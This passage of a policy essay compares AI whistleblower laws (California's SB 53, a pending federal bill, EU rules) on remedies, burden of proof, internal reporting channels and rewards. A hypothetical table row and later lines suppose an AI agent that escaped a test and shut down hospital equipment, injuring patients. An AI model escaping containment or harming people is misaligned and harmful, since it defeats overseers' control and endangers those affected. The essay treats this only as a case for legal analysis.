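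Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect people who report a serious danger, even when the danger breaks no law. It does not have SB 53's thresholds, and no contract could waive its protections. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither version passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

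States have had trouble passing protections too. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, which also required safety plans and incident reports, so its objection is little evidence of its view on whistleblower protection.

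### What the remedies are worth

A legal right to report helps only if an employee can prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

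SB 53 deals with this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this applies only to reports the law protects. A product's effect on children is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk, so an employee who raised it would probably have to show that the company had broken some other law.

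California can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat because damages can be much larger.

The federal bill would offer reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, but the value of the back pay depends on whether it includes equity. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If an engineer earning the median spends a year out of work, double back pay comes to about $1.1 million with equity included. If a court counts only salary, and half the engineer's pay was equity, the award just replaces the year's lost income. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover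 lost equity, but they want this written into the law.

Employees in the United States on work visas may worry more about having to leave the country than about money. If they lose their jobs, they can lose the right to stay, which makes it hard to bring a lawsuit. Ganz and Koch recommend letting such whistleblowers remain temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported occurred.

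### Reasonable belief and specific danger

Employees rarely have proof when they first see a problem, so most whistleblower laws protect a mistaken report if the employee had a reasonable belief that it was true. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. An engineer who misreads a log can keep their protection if other competent engineers might have misread it too.

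This standard suits slow-emerging harm surprisingly well. Suppose a company follows 200,000 heavy users of its chatbot for a year. At the background rate of 27 new psychotic illnesses per 100,000 people a year, it should find about 54 cases, but it finds 65. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 8% of the time, which is too often for the result to count as statistically significant in most scientific journals. A researcher could still reasonably believe that the chatbot was making people ill, or at least that someone should investigate.

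"Substantial and specific danger" is a harder test to meet. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never taken it to require a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. The court added that a harm likely to happen soon is more "specific" than one in the distant future. That puts people who warn about slow-emerging harms at a disadvantage. DuPont's scientists, for example, could not have said when the first cancer would appear among people whose drinking water contained PFOA from the plant.

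The same case may also help AI whistleblowers. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, had told the *Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. She couldn't say who would crash next, but in 2010 the court ruled that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. A researcher with the 65 cases could make a similar argument, although it is probably easier to link a car accident to having too few officers on patrol than to link a psychosis to a chatbot.

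Here is how the three sets of rules might apply to an AI company's employees.

| What the employee knows | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast-surfacing harm:** an agent escaped a test and shut down hospital equipment, injuring three patients, and the company missed the deadline for reporting it | Protected, since the company broke the reporting rule | Protected, for the same reason | Probably protected, since the company failed to respond to a clear danger |
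| **Slow-emerging harm:** heavy users of a chatbot seem to be developing psychosis more often | Probably not protected, since there is no single incident | Protected if the company ignored a duty to assess or report the harm | Arguable, since the danger is substantial but perhaps not specific |
| **Latent hazard:** the company skipped a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Protected if the company's framework promised the test | Protected if the AI Act required the test | Uncertain, since nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous |

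The hospital case is the easiest because the employee can cite the injuries, the log and the missed deadline. A whistleblower may also add the least there, since the hospital already knows that something is wrong. An employee could still tell investigators where the attack came from, which Hugging Face could not work out for itself.

An employee who reports the skipped test can't describe the danger, because the test was meant to find out whether there was one. Under SB 53, who can report the omission, and on what grounds, depends on what the company promised. If its published framework says that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law, and any employee can report it without showing that anyone is in danger. If the framework is vague, only a covered employee could report the omission, and they would need reasonable cause to believe that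 it created a catastrophic danger. Precise promises therefore make whistleblowing easier, which gives companies another reason to avoid making them.

The federal bill would similarly depend on other laws. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to follow their frameworks, a skipped test could become a violation of federal law that employees could report.

In the chatbot case, the federal bill's wording is the most promising of the three, but the employee can't be sure how a judge will read "specific". Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating that a danger may be specific even if it harms people gradually and no one can yet identify the victims.

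### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must update the person who made the report every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. At GM, the ignition problem passed between committees for years. Under this rule, the directors would have heard about a report within about three months, but they would also have needed to understand why it mattered, and GM's employees had described the stalling as a nuisance.

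Anonymity offers less protection than it appears to. SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and only a few people may have been in a position to write a report about one experiment. The law also lets employees use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

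LawAI also criticises the law for not specifying who should run the channel. If the company's lawyers run it, employees may hesitate to use it because those lawyers represent the company. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board oversee the channel, independently of the executives and the legal team.

Employees could judge a reporting channel better if they could read the company's policy before joining. They would learn who reads reports, though not whether anyone acts on them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is campaigning for the others to publish theirs.

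There is little direct evidence on that. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how many internal reports they receive or what they do about them. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish combined figures on the reports that office receives, but these will not include reports that stay inside a company.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. They found that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits later and paid less to settle them. One possible reason is that managers fixed the problems employees reported, but companies that encourage reports may also be better run.

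*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is less encouraging. Half of the whistleblowers in the study first reported internally, but at least 83% eventually reported externally. In at least 40% of the cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. But an employee whose manager promptly fixes the problem never becomes a well-known whistleblower, so a sample like this leaves out the cases in which internal reporting worked.

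### Who exposes wrongdoing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, the best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed about 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees therefore exposed more of these cases than auditors did, but more than four in five came out some other way.

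Ganz and Koch give a much higher figure, saying that whistleblowers reveal 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Their 40% need not conflict with the figure from Dyck and colleagues, who did not count cases like an employee reporting a colleague for padding his expenses. The figure from Dyck and colleagues is probably the better guide to cases where a company hides a danger from the public, though neither study measured those.

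Beri and Baker's 30 cases are closer to the subject because they include safety violations as well as fraud. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and covered 1978 to 2020. In 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Among the 19 ongoing cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, but the average was about seven because a few cases lasted much longer, one for 38 years.

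At least two-thirds of these whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come before they discovered it or after they first reported it.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects unclear records in some cases. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Dyck and colleagues similarly found that in 82% of their cases with a named employee, the person said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

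These numbers are imprecise because they come from only thirty cases. Even if the sample were random, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 73%. The sample also consists of famous whistleblowers who got their information out. A dismissal makes a better news story than a quiet correction, so the sample may exaggerate how often companies retaliate. The three-year median is probably too low, because the data exclude wrongdoing that nobody exposed.

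### Paying for information

Rewards, such as the 10% to 30% of penalties that the SEC pays, are meant to compensate whistleblowers for what they lose by reporting. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average was about $5 million each, but a few very large awards, including one of $279 million, raised it. Most people who contact the SEC get nothing. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

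The best evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from the study by Dyck and colleagues, which found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These lawsuits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Healthcare workers may also find fraud easier to spot, but a difference this large suggests that the rewards helped.

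Money was seldom the main motive in Beri and Baker's cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and 27% had some financial motive. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show what would happen if rewards were widely available. Beri and Baker find conflicting experimental evidence on whether payment crowds out moral motives. On balance they favour rewards, and suggest that AI whistleblowers may deserve more than 30% because of the lucrative careers they give up.

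Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill rewards whistleblowers. If a law did pay them 30% of the penalty, the amount would depend heavily on which rule the company had broken.

| Penalty | Amount | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $300,000 |
| The EPA's fine on DuPont | $10.25 million | $3.1 million |
| New Mexico's first verdict against Meta | $375 million | $112.5 million |
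| Harm that breaks no law | $0 | $0 |

The maximum reward for reporting a single violation of SB 53 would be less than a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a year. For a reward to offset the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million if the employee were certain to succeed, and about $13.3 million if the chance of success were 50%. A long investigation would raise the required penalty further, because at a discount rate of 8%, a reward that arrives in ten years is worth less than half as much today.

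Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties gives employees no financial reason to report a slow-emerging harm that breaks no law, because there is no penalty to share. Raising the share from 30% to 50% would make no difference. These rewards therefore favour reports about harms that legislators have already recognised over reports about new ones.

Insiders can sometimes get around this by reporting a company's false statement about a lawful danger instead of the danger itself, as Haugen did with Facebook. If a developer lied about its safety tests to win a federal contract, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act. Both routes require a false statement, so neither works against a company that says nothing about the danger.

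A legislature could instead pay a fixed amount for information that leads an agency to order a study, warn the public or require a safety change. A chemist who revealed DuPont's water tests in 1984 could then have earned a reward without anyone proving a violation. The agency would have to decide which information was valuable, and it could be too generous or too strict. It would also need a budget for rewards, since there would be no fine to fund them.

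### The case against wider protection

AI whistleblower laws have attracted less opposition than most AI regulation. Bullock and Arnold note that even some prominent critics of regulation reacted favourably to SB 53's protections, perhaps because a company can comply just by not punishing whistleblowers. People mostly disagree about how far such laws should go.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure about AI models would let a company hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods under the guise of a safety report. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

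Limiting who can receive a report largely addresses this concern. An engineer who describes a danger to a federal official in confidence gives nothing to a competitor. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who reveal secrets in this way, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. A law that protects reports of lawful dangers needs to extend this immunity to them. Otherwise, an employee who makes such a report could be safe from dismissal but still be sued over the secrets in it.

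Publicity can also create security risks. If an employee told a newspaper how a model could help someone make a weapon, a reader might try it. This is a good reason to send technical details to an official first, but a weaker one when harm emerges slowly, since nobody can misuse the news that heavy users of a chatbot are losing touch with reality. A law could allow public disclosure of such a danger when an authority has ignored it, as the EU Directive does, while keeping dangerous technical details confidential. Ganz and Koch nevertheless advise against including public disclosure in American bills, because it would be unprecedented there.

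The risk of mistaken alarms is harder to dismiss. AI safety teams are paid to imagine what could go wrong, and most of what they imagine won't happen. A wider law would produce more reports of dangers that turn out to be minor, and investigating them would take up companies' and officials' time. A resentful employee might also file a safety report to make themselves harder to fire. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a grudge, although their information was evidently good enough to expose real wrongdoing.

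Beri and Baker reply that a false report does little damage unless an agency acts on it. If companies could expect penalties whether or not they obeyed the law, they would have less reason to obey it, so the agency must sort reports well, and that takes staff. Critics of the SEC's programme say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips, or between 500 and 830 tips per person at the 2024 level. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but each could require someone who understands how developers train and test models.

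### Who would act on a report

A confidential report to an official is useful only if the official can do something about it. LawAI doubts that California's officials can. Under SB 53, reports of dangers that break no law go to the attorney general, who has no clear mandate to act on them. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does. An employee could report a danger as the law provides, keep their job and still see the model released.

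Slow replies also discourage people from reporting. The EU Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend similar deadlines for American laws, because potential whistleblowers otherwise tend to assume that nothing will happen.

In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure website, according to Mondaq. New York is a good state for this because its whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But someone who works in California would probably have to rely on that state's narrower protections.

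James can already bring cases over poor data security and hacking. From January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. These powers would help her act on a complaint about an escaped agent or a broken safety promise. A complaint that a chatbot was slowly making its users ill would be harder to pursue, and she would have to rely mainly on her general authority to enforce the law.
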